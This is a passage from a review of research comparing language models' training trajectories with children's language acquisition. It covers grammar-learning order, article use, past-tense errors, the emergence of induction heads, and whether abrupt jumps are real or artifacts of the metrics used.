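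Word difficulty for the models was only modestly related to word difficulty for children, and only at intermediate amounts of training. The test used only names for visible objects, so it could not show whether a model trained on images as well as text would learn "ball" before "the". Ficarra and colleagues cite 2024 work by Zhuang and colleagues in which models trained on both images and text followed more human-like learning trajectories than usual. Vision may therefore bring the order of learning closer to children's even where it does not change the pace.

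## The order in which grammar is learned

Compared with children, text-only models are at less of a disadvantage in learning grammar than in learning words like "ball". The choice between "eats" and "eat" depends on other words in the sentence, which are all in the training text. If models and children learn anything in the same order, grammar is a likely candidate.

### Different networks, similar order

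Much of this research uses BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, with each set testing one point of English grammar. In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) trained several small GPT-2 models and another type of transformer, and scored their checkpoints on all 67 sets. They then correlated these scores between models. A high correlation means that two models are strong and weak on the same points of grammar, which matching averages would not show.

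By step 10,000, models with different random seeds did well on very similar sets of grammatical phenomena, even though they still predicted text poorly. When Choshen and colleagues compared GPT-2 models of two sizes at the same level of prediction error, the models' scores across phenomena correlated above 0.9. The training text mattered more than the seed, but its influence shrank as training went on. The order is not simply a product of the BLiMP grammar benchmark, since 5-gram models with similar average scores did well on different phenomena.

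Some of the early success has little to do with grammar. A 1-gram model, which ignores context, got every pair right in seven of the sets and every pair wrong in eight. In one set about reflexive pronouns, a model can get a perfect score by always preferring words like "she" to words like "herself". The neural models started well on some sets of this kind and then got worse, probably because they came to rely less on simple word statistics. A drop in score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost a rule it had learned.

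Choshen and colleagues also compared the models with adults, but not with children. The correlation between the models' scores and the adults' scores rose during training but stayed below 0.5.

In *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024) looked at the learning curve for each set separately. They trained four small models on up to 100 million tokens and compared them with six Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They sorted the curves partly by eye, so the percentages are approximate.

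| Shape of the learning curve | Small models | Pythia models |
|---|---|---|
| Fast rise, then flat | 33% | 46% |
| S-shaped (slow start, fast rise, then flat) | 12% | 13% |
| U-shaped (a dip, then recovery) | 12% | 4% |
| Flat throughout | 15% | 15% |
| Erratic or declining | 27% | 22% |

Averages hide much of this variety. Within subject-verb agreement, some accuracy curves rose while others fell, sometimes almost symmetrically. Evanson and colleagues found a likely cause in their own models, which at first favoured plural verbs whatever the subject. Accuracy rose sharply on sentences that needed a plural verb and fell on those that needed a singular one.

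Nearly half of the curves in the smallest Pythia model were S-shaped, the shape closest to an abrupt stage. Pythia models with 160 million parameters or more had no such curves. The spacing of the checkpoints may be part of the reason. Even in the first tenth of training, they were about 3 billion tokens apart on average, so a large model's slow start could easily fall between two of them. Bunzeck and Zarrieß also cite 2024 work by Chen and colleagues, who found a sudden drop in loss when attention heads began to follow sentence structure.

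### Three stages in Hebrew-speaking children

Evanson and colleagues (2023) made the best-known claim that language models and children learn grammar in the same order. They took their Hebrew data from Friedmann, Belletti and Rizzi (2021), who looked for 11 structures in the children's speech and sorted them into three stages.

*Acquisition in Babies and Machines* (Rossi, Formichi and colleagues, 2025) describes the theory behind the stages, which is called Growing Trees. Linguists draw a sentence as a tree, with the verb and its subject low down, question words higher up, and the words that introduce embedded clauses higher still. According to the theory, young children can use only the bottom of the tree. Each new layer that becomes available is a stage in a strong sense, because it makes all the structures that need it possible at once, with no fixed order among them.

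| Stage | What children begin to say | What Evanson and colleagues tested in models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple sentences with a subject and a verb | Agreement in simple sentences |
| 2 | Yes/no questions, most questions with words like "what", and sentences that begin with an adverb | Agreement in questions |
| 3 | Relative clauses, other embedded clauses, "why" questions and sentences with a fronted topic | Agreement across a relative clause |

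Evanson and colleagues trained 48 GPT-2 models on the same 181 megabytes of Wikipedia text, each with a different seed. Every 100 steps, they tested the models on 96 sets of minimal pairs from BLiMP and two similar collections. All the models ended above chance on 64 of the sets. Evanson and colleagues ranked these 64 sets by how long each model took to learn them, and the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.743.

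Evanson and colleagues divided the test sets into early, middle and late groups, but the models learned all three in parallel. The models' scores on 95% of the tests were already improving within the first 300 training steps.

The comparison with children covers only three structures, one from each stage, because the other structures had no good counterpart among the models' tests. Of the 48 models, 46 learned the three in the same order as children.

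### How much the match is worth

Evanson and colleagues put the probability of this result arising by chance at (1/6)⁴⁶, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁶. One in six is the right figure for a single model, because three items can come in six orders. But raising it to the 46th power treats the models as independent trials, and they all had the same architecture and training text. If those two things fixed the order, all 48 models would agree with one another, and there would still be a one-in-six chance that they all agreed with the children. Training more seeds shows that the order is reliable for GPT-2 on this text, but it adds almost nothing to the evidence for a parallel with children. A match on all 11 structures would be much stronger evidence, since a random order respects the three stages only once in 11,550 times.

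This order may be more likely than one in six because of how the tests are built. All three measure whether the verb agrees with its subject. In the simple sentences the two are next to each other, while in the hardest test a clause with its own noun comes between them. Almost any learner would master the first before the last, which makes this what Brainerd calls a measurement sequence.

The children's data also measure something other than agreement. A child can get credit for a relative clause by saying "the boy that I saw", which doesn't show any command of agreement across the clause. Evanson and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is only a proxy for knowing the structure.

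The models also passed the hardest test by a shortcut. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", a model can pick the right verb by matching it to the nearest noun, because both nouns are singular. In "The cats of the lady are hungry", matching the nearest noun gives the wrong verb. When Evanson and colleagues scored the two kinds of sentence separately, the models never got above chance on the second kind if a relative clause came between subject and verb. They barely reached chance with phrases like "of the lady", which the paper assigned to the second stage. The 48 models therefore hadn't learned to handle relative clauses, the third-stage structure, so its place in their order of learning means little. A larger GPT-2 with about 200 times as much training text scored above 75% on the difficult sentences, which suggests that the small training set was at least partly responsible.

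The match also depends on the 55% threshold. Under the study's 90% rule, which counts a skill as learned once it reaches 90% of its own final accuracy, the models learned agreement in simple sentences among the last skills and a long-distance question structure among the first. Evanson and colleagues suspect that models can reach 90% of a low final score by luck.

The paper acknowledges several other limitations. The study used one architecture and one body of text, tested children and models in different ways, and could not determine whether the order came from the frequency of the structures or their complexity. It provides good evidence that similar models learn grammar in a similar order, but very little evidence that children share this order.

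The finding that models learn structures in parallel counts against a close resemblance. If Growing Trees is right, children cannot begin to use relative clauses until the necessary layer is available, whereas the models' scores on late tests rose almost from the first step. The children's recordings cannot settle whether children learn this way, because they were used only to check whether a structure was present. An early rise in a model's score also does not prove that the model has begun to learn the rule, because it can pass some of these tests using word frequency alone.

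### All three stages in Italian

Rossi and colleagues tested the stages more fully, using 8,900 Italian sentences of 17 types. They compared Growing Trees with a rival, the Neo-Emergentist approach, which holds that children first make broad grammatical distinctions and then refine them. On that view, basic questions should come as early as simple sentences.

For each sentence they measured perplexity, which is higher when a model gives the sentence's words lower probabilities. Mean perplexity increased from stage to stage in all four models they tested. In the largest, with 7 billion parameters, it rose from 32 to 41 to 49. Grouping the sentences by the three Growing Trees stages helped predict the probabilities each model gave them, even after allowing for sentence length. Grouping them by the rival theory's two stages did not help.

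There were clear exceptions. "Why" questions, which children learn late, had a perplexity of only about 30, while simple transitive sentences from the first stage had about 52. More importantly, perplexity measures how unexpected a sentence is, and every sentence in the test was grammatical. A model that had fully learned a rare structure would still give it a higher perplexity than a common one.

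Three of the four models were also fully trained, so they provide no evidence about the order of learning. Rossi and colleagues followed only the fourth during training. It was a small model trained in repeated passes through 3 million tokens of Italian child-directed speech. It separated first-stage sentences most clearly from the rest, and the gap between the second and third stages narrowed but did not close. This result fits the children's order better than the three agreement tests do, but only as an order of predictability.

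### Questions and displaced words

In "Who did the teacher like?", the word "who" is the object of "like" but comes at the start of the sentence. Linguists call "who" a filler and the empty place after "like" a gap. The same relation holds in "The author, the teacher liked", a pattern called topicalization. Children understand some of these relations by about 18 months, according to research that Desai and Nair (2026) cite in *Filling in the Mechanisms*.

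Desai and Nair looked for the relation inside a GPT-2 model trained on a childhood's worth of text, about 100 million words. Their method begins with two sentences, one with a filler ("Who did the teacher like") and one without ("Did the teacher like"). After the first, the model should expect a question mark, and after the second a word such as "him". At one position in the sentence, they replace the model's internal representation h of the second sentence with

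h′ = h + a(a·(s − h))

where s is the representation of the first sentence and a is a direction found by training. This transfers only the part of the difference that lies along a. If the model now expects a question mark, that direction carries information about the filler. The score is the logarithm of the factor by which the change raises the odds of the question mark against "him".

For questions, the score was about 0.8 after 1 million tokens, about 3 after 10 million and 10.6 after 100 million. It passed 8, which Desai and Nair count as a strong effect, only after about 50 million. They conclude that the model needs far more text than children do. Strong effects did require several times as much language as an 18-month-old has heard, but a score of 3 is not negligible. With natural logarithms, a score of 3 means the change multiplied the odds by about 20. The comparison is also between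 a measurement inside a network and the behaviour of infants, so the size of the gap in learning speed is uncertain.

The model learned about fillers in questions and in topicalization at nearly the same time. The final score for topicalization was 9.8, although the pattern is almost absent from speech to children. A direction learned from one structure also worked on the other, but less well, with scores of 6.2 and 7.8 depending on which structure it was learned from. In Friedmann and colleagues' stages, children learn topicalization after most questions, but by this measure the model had no such delay.

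### "The" and "a"

Articles allow a closer comparison, because English-speaking children use them early and often. In a study by La Fiandra and colleagues, four children started with "a", while the small Pythia model started with "the". The researchers suggest that the model started with "the" because it is about twice as common in English, and that children may find "the" harder because it requires a sense of which object the listener has in mind. The order in children is uncertain, however, since some laboratory studies have found that they overuse "the".

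Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026), in *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, tested how well learners use articles once they have acquired them. In conversations between 12 children aged two to three and their mothers, they found each place where a child said "the" or "a" with a noun. They then gave 45 models the preceding conversation and the child's sentence, and calculated the probability each model assigned to each article in that place.

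One of Vázquez Martínez and Yang's two measures is overlap, the share of nouns that a speaker uses with both articles. Low overlap might mean that a child has memorized phrases such as "the bathroom" and "a bath", or only that the child uses many nouns just once or twice, as even a speaker who combines articles and nouns freely will. Vázquez Martínez and Yang therefore calculated how much overlap to expect from a speaker who combines them freely. The children's overlap was 0.251, and the expected figure was 0.242. Thirty of the 45 models also came close enough to their expected figures to pass.

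The other measure is how often speakers switch between "a" and "the" when they repeat a noun the other person has just used. If a mother offers to make a gate, a child might answer "Found a gate", keeping her article. If she asks what happens in the carwash, the child might say that the train has "had a carwash", changing it. Adults talking to each other changed the article 21.5% of the time, and the children 22.6%. Models trained on about 10 million words, an amount comparable to the children's experience, typically changed it much more often, and two of the better ones did so about 43% of the time. The models had learned that both articles can go with a noun, but not when a speaker would use each.

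Only two models passed both tests, one trained on 100 million words and the other on 30 billion. Small differences could decide whether a model passed, because the criterion was that its results did not differ significantly from the human benchmark. One model that changed articles 23.9% of the time passed, while GPT-2, at 25.2%, failed. The large gap at child-scale amounts of text is more reliable. It also shows the limits of minimal pairs, since one model chose the same article as the child about 90% of the time and still failed the conversational test.

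### Verb meaning and sentence structure

Children seem to use the structure of a sentence to work out what its verb means, an idea known as syntactic bootstrapping. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) asked whether models learn verb meaning or syntax first. They trained GPT-2 models on four equally large collections of text: child-directed speech, adult conversation, Wikipedia, and other written English.

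The researchers tested verb meaning by replacing the verb in a real sentence with another of similar frequency. A model should prefer "You can sit out here by me on the other stool" to the same sentence with "try" in place of "sit". They tested syntax with subject-verb agreement. With all four kinds of text, scores for verb meaning rose before scores for agreement. The gap was largest with child-directed speech. After one pass through that data, the models scored almost 80% on verb meaning and under 60% on agreement. Agreement scores caught up sooner with written text.

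This order depends partly on the choice of tests. Choosing between "sit" and "try" may be easier than making a verb agree with a distant subject. Child-directed sentences also average only 4.6 words, so they probably offer little practice with distant subjects.

The meaning test also depends on syntax. When Padovani and colleagues shuffled the words within each training sentence, accuracy on verb meaning fell by 13 percentage points for child-directed speech. It fell less when they kept the word order and replaced other words around the verb. They infer that word order matters more than which words surround a verb, but the comparison is uneven because they shuffled all the words in the child-directed text and replaced only about 10% of them. Shuffling affected models trained on adult conversation about as much as those trained on child-directed speech, so the advantage may come from spoken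 language in general.

Padovani and colleagues did not compare these curves with data from children. A model that learns verb meaning before agreement would resemble a child who knows many verbs before mastering agreement, but this would not show that the child and the model learned in the same way.

### Childlike errors

A shared order would be more convincing evidence of a resemblance if models also made the mistakes children make. The most famous example is the English past tense. Children often say "went" at first, later start to say "goed", and eventually return to "went". The usual explanation for this U-shaped curve in accuracy is that children learn the "-ed" rule and apply it too widely.

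In 1986, the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a simple neural network on pairs such as "go" and "went". *Not quite there yet* (2021) recounts that, like children, the network passed through a "goed" phase, apparently without anyone giving it a rule. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that this phase came mostly from the order in which Rumelhart and McClelland had presented the verbs. The past tense debate that followed was about whether such networks could replace theories in which the mind uses grammatical rules.

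Even at the worst point, children overregularize less than 10% of the time, according to *A Theory of Language Learning* (2021). *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) points out that they do so whether or not the regular pattern is the most frequent. They rarely make the opposite error, such as turning "ping" into "pang".

Kirov and Cotterell (2018) reopened the debate in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* with a more modern network, whose errors on irregular verbs came and went. They note that children also oscillate between right and wrong forms of many irregular verbs. Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Evaluating the Evaluation of Neural Morphological Inflection Models*, reply that research on children has never reported such oscillating learning. The two sides may mean different things by oscillation, since a child can say both "came" and "comed"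 in the same month without their overall accuracy rising and falling.

Kodner and colleagues trained three recent networks on no more than 1,000 words, chosen to resemble what children know. Children learning Arabic go through two U-shaped phases with plurals, in which they apply the regular feminine ending to nouns that should have a different plural. But the best network improved steadily, and most of its errors involved irregular plural patterns in ways that are very rare in children. In English, one type of network applied regular patterns to irregular words more often than it made the reverse error, but the difference was much smaller than the roughly tenfold difference in children. Another type most often made the reverse error or produced unnatural forms.

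Some of these mistakes look more adult than childlike. The networks in *Falling Through the Gaps* (2021) seemed to form past tenses by resemblance to verbs they knew, which adults sometimes do with invented verbs but children do not. Payne and Kodner (2025), in *Some innate characteristics of neural network models of morphological inflection*, argue that such faults have persisted since the 1980s even as accuracy has improved. But all these networks learned to turn one form of a word into another, not to predict running text. Bunzeck and Zarrieß found their U-shaped curves in language models, but a dip in a minimal-pair score can have many causes besides an overused rule.

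Language models also write differently from how children speak. The children in La Fiandra and colleagues' study often left out a required article, while the Pythia model never did. *Architecture- and data-constrained LLMs don't produce childlike language* (2026) reports a broader test of GPT-2, which limited the number of layers, attention heads or training steps, the size of the internal representations, or the length of the context. None of the models produced childlike patterns of language. The result for training steps is the most relevant to child development, because it means that a model stopped early does not resemble a younger child.

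Fully trained models resemble children somewhat more when asked to imitate them, but they are playing a role. In *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026), the speech that models generated for children became more grammatical with age, as real children's does. The classifier used to measure this was unreliable outside the age range it was trained on, and it also gave lower scores to the clipped sentences that adults use with toddlers. In *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Describe Pictures Like Children?* (2025), researchers asked models to describe picture stories as children would. The models' spelling was correct, but their vocabulary and sentence length were unlike those of real children.

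Vázquez Martínez and Yang point to differences between languages as a harder test. English-speaking children say things like "He eat cookies" for years, while Spanish-speaking children rarely make the equivalent mistake. Children learning Italian or Mandarin use grammatical subjects as adults do by about age two, but children learning English don't until about four. If models trained on these languages showed the same delays and errors, that would be much better evidence of a shared path than learning three structures in the same order as children.

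## Sudden changes in attention and the start of in-context learning

Most learning curves for words and grammar rise too gradually to look like stages. The best-known abrupt change in language model training is in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses earlier words to predict the next one. Within a short stretch of training, models become much better at continuing patterns in their input. Researchers have identified parts of the network that produce this improvement.

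### How two attention heads continue a pattern

A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every word as a long list of numbers. Each layer has several attention heads, which add information from earlier words to these representations. For each word, a head calculates how well every earlier word matches it and copies information mostly from the best matches.

Two attention heads in different layers can together complete the sequence A B … A with B. For example, if each word is one token, they can continue "Mr Dursley avoided Mrs Potter because Mr" with "Dursley".

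1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, copies to each word the identity of the word before it. The representation of "Dursley" now includes the information that "Mr" came just before.
2. At the second "Mr", an induction head in a later layer searches for words that came just after an earlier "Mr". The only match is "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies the identity of "Dursley" to the current position, which raises the probability that the model gives "Dursley" as the next word.

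The same two heads work for any A and B. A 2-gram model can predict "Dursley" after "Mr" only if the pair occurs in its training text, but an induction head can use a pair that has occurred just once, a few words earlier. Researchers therefore test for induction heads by repeating a sequence of random tokens. During the repeat, they check whether a head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's probability.

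Induction is a simple form of in-context learning, in which a model uses earlier parts of the same text to improve its predictions, without changing its weights. A harder form is learning a task from examples. A capable model that is given three English words with their French translations, and then a fourth English word, will translate the fourth into French.

### The original finding

The claim that induction heads form abruptly and bring in-context learning with them comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic. They analysed 34 transformers over the course of training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The difference is larger when a model makes better use of the tokens in between.

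In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 as training went from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, then stayed about the same. At 0.4 nats, a model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period, when the loss curve also had a small bump. No scheduled change in the training settings coincided with the bump.

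The models' predictions changed as one would expect from induction heads. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, they became much better at completing "The Dursleys" when the phrase recurred. They also became worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appeared, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" the previous two times. This is loosely like a child saying "goed", because in both cases a useful new rule causes an error that was less common before.

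Olsson and colleagues had three kinds of evidence that the heads caused the improvement:

- **One-layer models.** An induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer. Models with only one layer never formed induction heads and gained little in-context learning.
- **A change of architecture.** In some models, they let each head match words using a mixture of the current and previous token, so that one layer was enough. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual.
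- **Removal.** When they disabled the induction heads in small models that had only attention layers, almost all of the in-context learning disappeared.

The evidence for large models was weaker. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models and had only 15 checkpoints for some of them. They also acknowledged that both changes might have a common cause, such as the model developing a general ability to combine its layers.

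Later studies examined the transition more closely in simplified models. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss of a small transformer trained on an artificial task fell suddenly to nearly zero just as its induction heads formed. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the length of the text, so doubling the length would make it take about four times as long. If this also holds in full-sized models, the timing of the transition depends partly on the text length the developer chooses.

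### Which heads do the work

Later research has revised the claim that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task shared by a set of examples, such as giving a word's opposite. To find function-vector heads, researchers give a model examples with the answers shuffled, so there is no task to infer. They then replace one head's output with its average output on unshuffled examples. If the correct answer becomes more probable, that head carries information about the task.

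Yin and Steinhardt removed function-vector heads and induction heads from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced the models' ability to learn tasks from ten examples. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the function-vector heads did little more damage than removing random heads. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

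The result depends on how researchers define in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the difference in loss between early and late tokens. By this measure, induction heads still mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. The original finding therefore holds for this measure, but it does not extend to learning a task from examples. Models may also use related mechanisms for more abstract patterns. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which closely resemble function-vector heads.

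In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared sharply at around step 1,000 (about 2 billion tokens), while function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens) and strengthened gradually until the end of training. The models' ability to learn from examples began to improve when the induction heads appeared and continued to improve gradually.

Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but found none that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. The later ability would then depend on the earlier one, but some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. A direct test would be to block induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form, which they leave to future work.

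### One transition or several

During training, many heads also come to give most of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever it is. Researchers call these heads attention sinks. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) asked whether sinks and induction heads form together, and examined ten checkpoints from each of three models that use about a billion parameters per token. One of them, OLMoE, has about 7 billion parameters in total.

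| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint with at least three strong induction heads | 6 billion tokens | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| First checkpoint where at least half of all heads are sinks | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |
| Growth in the number of sinks | Gradual | Sharp | Gradual |

The gap between the two milestones was 11-fold in one OLMo model and 21-fold in the other, so these were separate events. The separation is less clear in Pythia, where about 11% of heads were already sinks at the checkpoint where induction heads first appeared.

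The growth in OLMo 1B may also have been less sudden than it looks. The share of sinks rose from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints, but those checkpoints were 147 billion tokens apart, about half of a full Pythia run. The whole transition that Olsson and colleagues described took about 2.5 billion tokens.

Xu also found that the heads responsible for induction changed over time, although the models could still perform induction. Of the heads in either the first or the final set of induction heads, only about a third were in both. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads gave the relevant word more than 150 times as much attention as other words, but by the end of training this had fallen to 3 times or less. Unlike the induction heads, the sinks kept their role.

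The overlap figure is rough because each model had only a few strong induction heads. In OLMo 1B, the overlap was low only because new heads joined. Some heads also kept contributing to induction after they stopped passing the test for it, so the figure probably makes turnover look larger than it was.

Despite this turnover, in-context learning does not appear to decline later in training in these models. The difference in loss that Olsson and colleagues measured stayed roughly constant after the transition, and the Pythia models kept getting better at learning from examples. Some individual heads do weaken after the transition, and models' surprisal becomes a worse fit to human reading times. Broad averages would not reveal a decline on particular tasks, which could still occur if, for instance, a model came to rely on knowledge stored in its weights instead of the text it was reading.

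### Attention that follows grammar

Some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "builds ugly nests", one head might connect "nests" with "ugly", while another connects it with "builds". In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) call this pattern syntactic attention structure and study how it develops in BERT, a model that fills in missing words.

They trained three BERT models with different seeds. To measure the attention structure, they chose the best attention head for each grammatical relation and checked how often it attended most strongly to the correct word. They tested the models' grammar with BLiMP, the collection of minimal pairs. Between about training steps 20,000 and 30,000, the loss fell steeply in all three models. The attention structure appeared suddenly at the start of this fall and soon levelled off. BLiMP scores began to rise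 sharply only after that.

This order does not show that the grammar scores depend on the attention structure. Among 25 finished BERT models with different seeds, those with more of the structure were no better at grammar. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened during training by adding a term to the loss:

L = L₀ + λS

Here L₀ is the ordinary loss and S is the amount of attention between grammatically related words. A positive λ penalises this attention, and a negative λ rewards it.

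| Training | Grammar score at step 100,000 | Grammar score at step 300,000 | Loss at step 100,000 | Loss at step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74% | 75% | 1.77 | 1.55 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 67% | 62% | 2.02 | 1.76 |
| Structure encouraged throughout | 74% | 77% | 2.39 | 2.17 |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 75% | 76% | 1.75 | 1.55 |

Suppressing the structure lowered the grammar scores, and the sudden rise no longer clearly occurred. The penalty also raised the models' loss, but the models that Chen and colleagues rewarded for the structure had an even higher loss, and their grammar scores did not suffer. This makes it more likely that the attention structure itself matters for grammar, and less likely that the penalty simply made the models worse at everything. The structure is not essential for all grammar, because the suppressed models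 still scored above the 50% expected from guessing.

Without the structure, the models' loss began to fall quickly at about step 6,000, much earlier than usual. Chen and colleagues present evidence that the models had instead learned to rely more on distant words and less on sentence structure. This may be why briefly suppressing the structure gave a small advantage at step 100,000, which had disappeared by step 300,000.

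When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty early, the structure appeared as usual or even sooner, but when they waited too long, the sudden rise in structure never came. The models were training under ordinary conditions by then, so the outcome depended on their history as well as their current conditions. This resembles hysteresis, one of the stronger signs of a true transition in van der Maas and Molenaar's list. A full test for hysteresis would raise and lower the penalty gradually and check whether the structure appears and disappears at different points.

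Removing the penalty midway through the early fall in loss produced the worst models. Catastrophe theory also predicts unusual sensitivity to disturbance near a transition. However, these results come from one type of model, and Chen and colleagues note that the abrupt changes might disappear under different training settings.

### Does the jump come from the scoring?

A test score can rise suddenly even when the model changes gradually. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the reported jumps from smaller models that lack an ability entirely to larger models that have it came from the researchers' choice of metric. The same argument applies to checkpoints of a single model.

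Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit answer and has the same chance of getting each digit right. If the test gives credit only when all ten are correct, the score is that chance raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of correct digits | Answers that are entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
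| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The model's accuracy per digit improves steadily from 50% to 80%, but its score on the all-or-nothing test is still very low. Most of the apparent progress on that test comes at the end. Quanta Magazine reports that Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real addition problems. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, larger models improved gradually and predictably.

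Minimal pairs have a similar problem, because a model gets full credit for a pair as soon as it assigns the correct sentence a slightly higher probability. If many pairs in a set are about equally hard, a small, steady change in these probabilities could make the model switch to the right answer on most of them at nearly the same time.

The objection does not explain the induction transition. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as a difference in loss, which has no pass/fail threshold, and measured the heads by how much attention they gave to the right token. Chen and colleagues also repeated their analysis with continuous measures, using the attention on the grammatically related word and the correct sentence's share of the probability given to the pair. The changes remained abrupt. They were also abrupt when plotted against how far the weights had moved, so they did not come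 merely from the optimiser taking larger steps at that moment.

Even a continuous measure can exaggerate a jump. Suppose the log odds that a model chooses the right sentence rise in equal steps from −6 to −3, 0, 3 and 6. The probability then rises from 0.2% to 5%, 50%, 95% and 99.8%, which looks abrupt. Changes in loss are therefore better evidence of a sudden change than changes in probability.

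This also weakens another reply to Schaeffer and colleagues. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) evaluated checkpoints on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. Scores began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even on two continuous measures. But both measures were based on probabilities, and the threshold might also partly reflect when models learned to handle multiple-choice questions at all.

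Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed a large collection of benchmarks and found that most metrics showed no sudden jumps. But *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that their criterion could miss clear ones. If four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the criterion would not count the final jump. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues themselves accepted that some real discontinuities might exist and encouraged researchers to look for them inside the models.

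### Jumps that the average conceals

A smooth loss curve can also hide sudden changes. Suppose a text contains 100 equally common kinds of token, and a model's loss on each kind drops suddenly by 2 bits, each at a different training step. The average loss falls by only 0.02 bits at a time, so its curve looks smooth, as does the average score of children who each switch strategy on a different night.

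Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that such concealed jumps are frequent. Their method, POLCA, separates changes in the loss by the direction in which the weights are moving, then groups examples whose loss changes similarly. In models trained on arithmetic and on English, some of these groups corresponded to recognizable skills that improved suddenly.

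A search through many groups of examples is likely to find some steep loss curves by chance, so the result is most convincing where a group has a clear meaning. Still, the result shows that a smooth overall loss curve is weak evidence of gradual learning. Other researchers look for hidden transitions in the geometry of the loss, without choosing particular examples. Models' recall of facts also goes through plateaus that do not appear in the overall loss.

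### Which abilities change abruptly

The best-known example of sudden improvement is grokking, which researchers first described in small networks trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic. The network soon gets almost every training example right but fails on new ones. After many more passes through the same examples, it begins to get the new ones right too. Ordinary pretraining has no such division into training and test examples, and most of the text is used only once.

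Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues created a substitute in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026). For each minimal pair, they took the shortest phrases that contained the grammatical contrast, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches", and counted the pair as familiar if either phrase appeared in the training text. They trained small models with 35 to 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps.

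On five points of grammar, the main 60-million-parameter model reached 80% accuracy on familiar pairs 100 to 900 steps before it did on unfamiliar ones. Random divisions of the pairs into groups of the same sizes rarely produced such long delays. The difference between the log probabilities of the two sentences in each pair mostly rose over the same period as accuracy, while the training loss fell smoothly. So the models seem to have learned some grammar first in familiar phrases and then more generally.

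The resemblance to grokking is limited. The delay was short, and a delay between two groups doesn't mean that either group improved abruptly. Familiar phrases also tend to contain more common words, which models learn earlier anyway, and the random divisions did not control for this. Some phrases may have appeared in the text only after the model had started to get them right, because a phrase counted as familiar if it occurred at any point in the 2,000 steps. Only six of BLiMP's 67 sets met the study's conditions, mostly because the models learned the others too early or too poorly, and one of the six showed no delay.

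*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared several abilities within one training run, using 37 early checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. The study relied on linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal representations to try to tell two kinds of sentence apart. One probe had to distinguish "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". A harder one had to distinguish lying to protect a brother from lying to humiliate him.

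| What the probe had to detect | Step at which accuracy reached 70% | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from the words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A morally loaded word | 1,000 | 96% | 86% |
| Positive or negative wording | 2,000 | 98% | 80% |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | 5,000 | 77% | 63% |
| Grammatical or ungrammatical wording | 6,000 | 77% | 59% |

Reblitz-Richardson describes the first two as step-like and the last two as gradual, and suggests that abilities emerge sharply when a model can acquire them from individual words. But the order in the table exactly matches how well a classifier given only the words does on each test, so it may reflect the tests more than the model. The last two probes also reached 70% only when they were close to their final accuracy, which makes them look later.

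Even the contrast between sharp and gradual is uncertain. Accuracy on morally loaded words was 59% before training, about 75% at step 1,000 and 94% at step 4,000, so the rise took several checkpoints. The checkpoints were about 2 billion tokens apart, which is almost as long as the entire transition that Olsson and colleagues described. Reblitz-Richardson does not claim that any of the changes was discontinuous.

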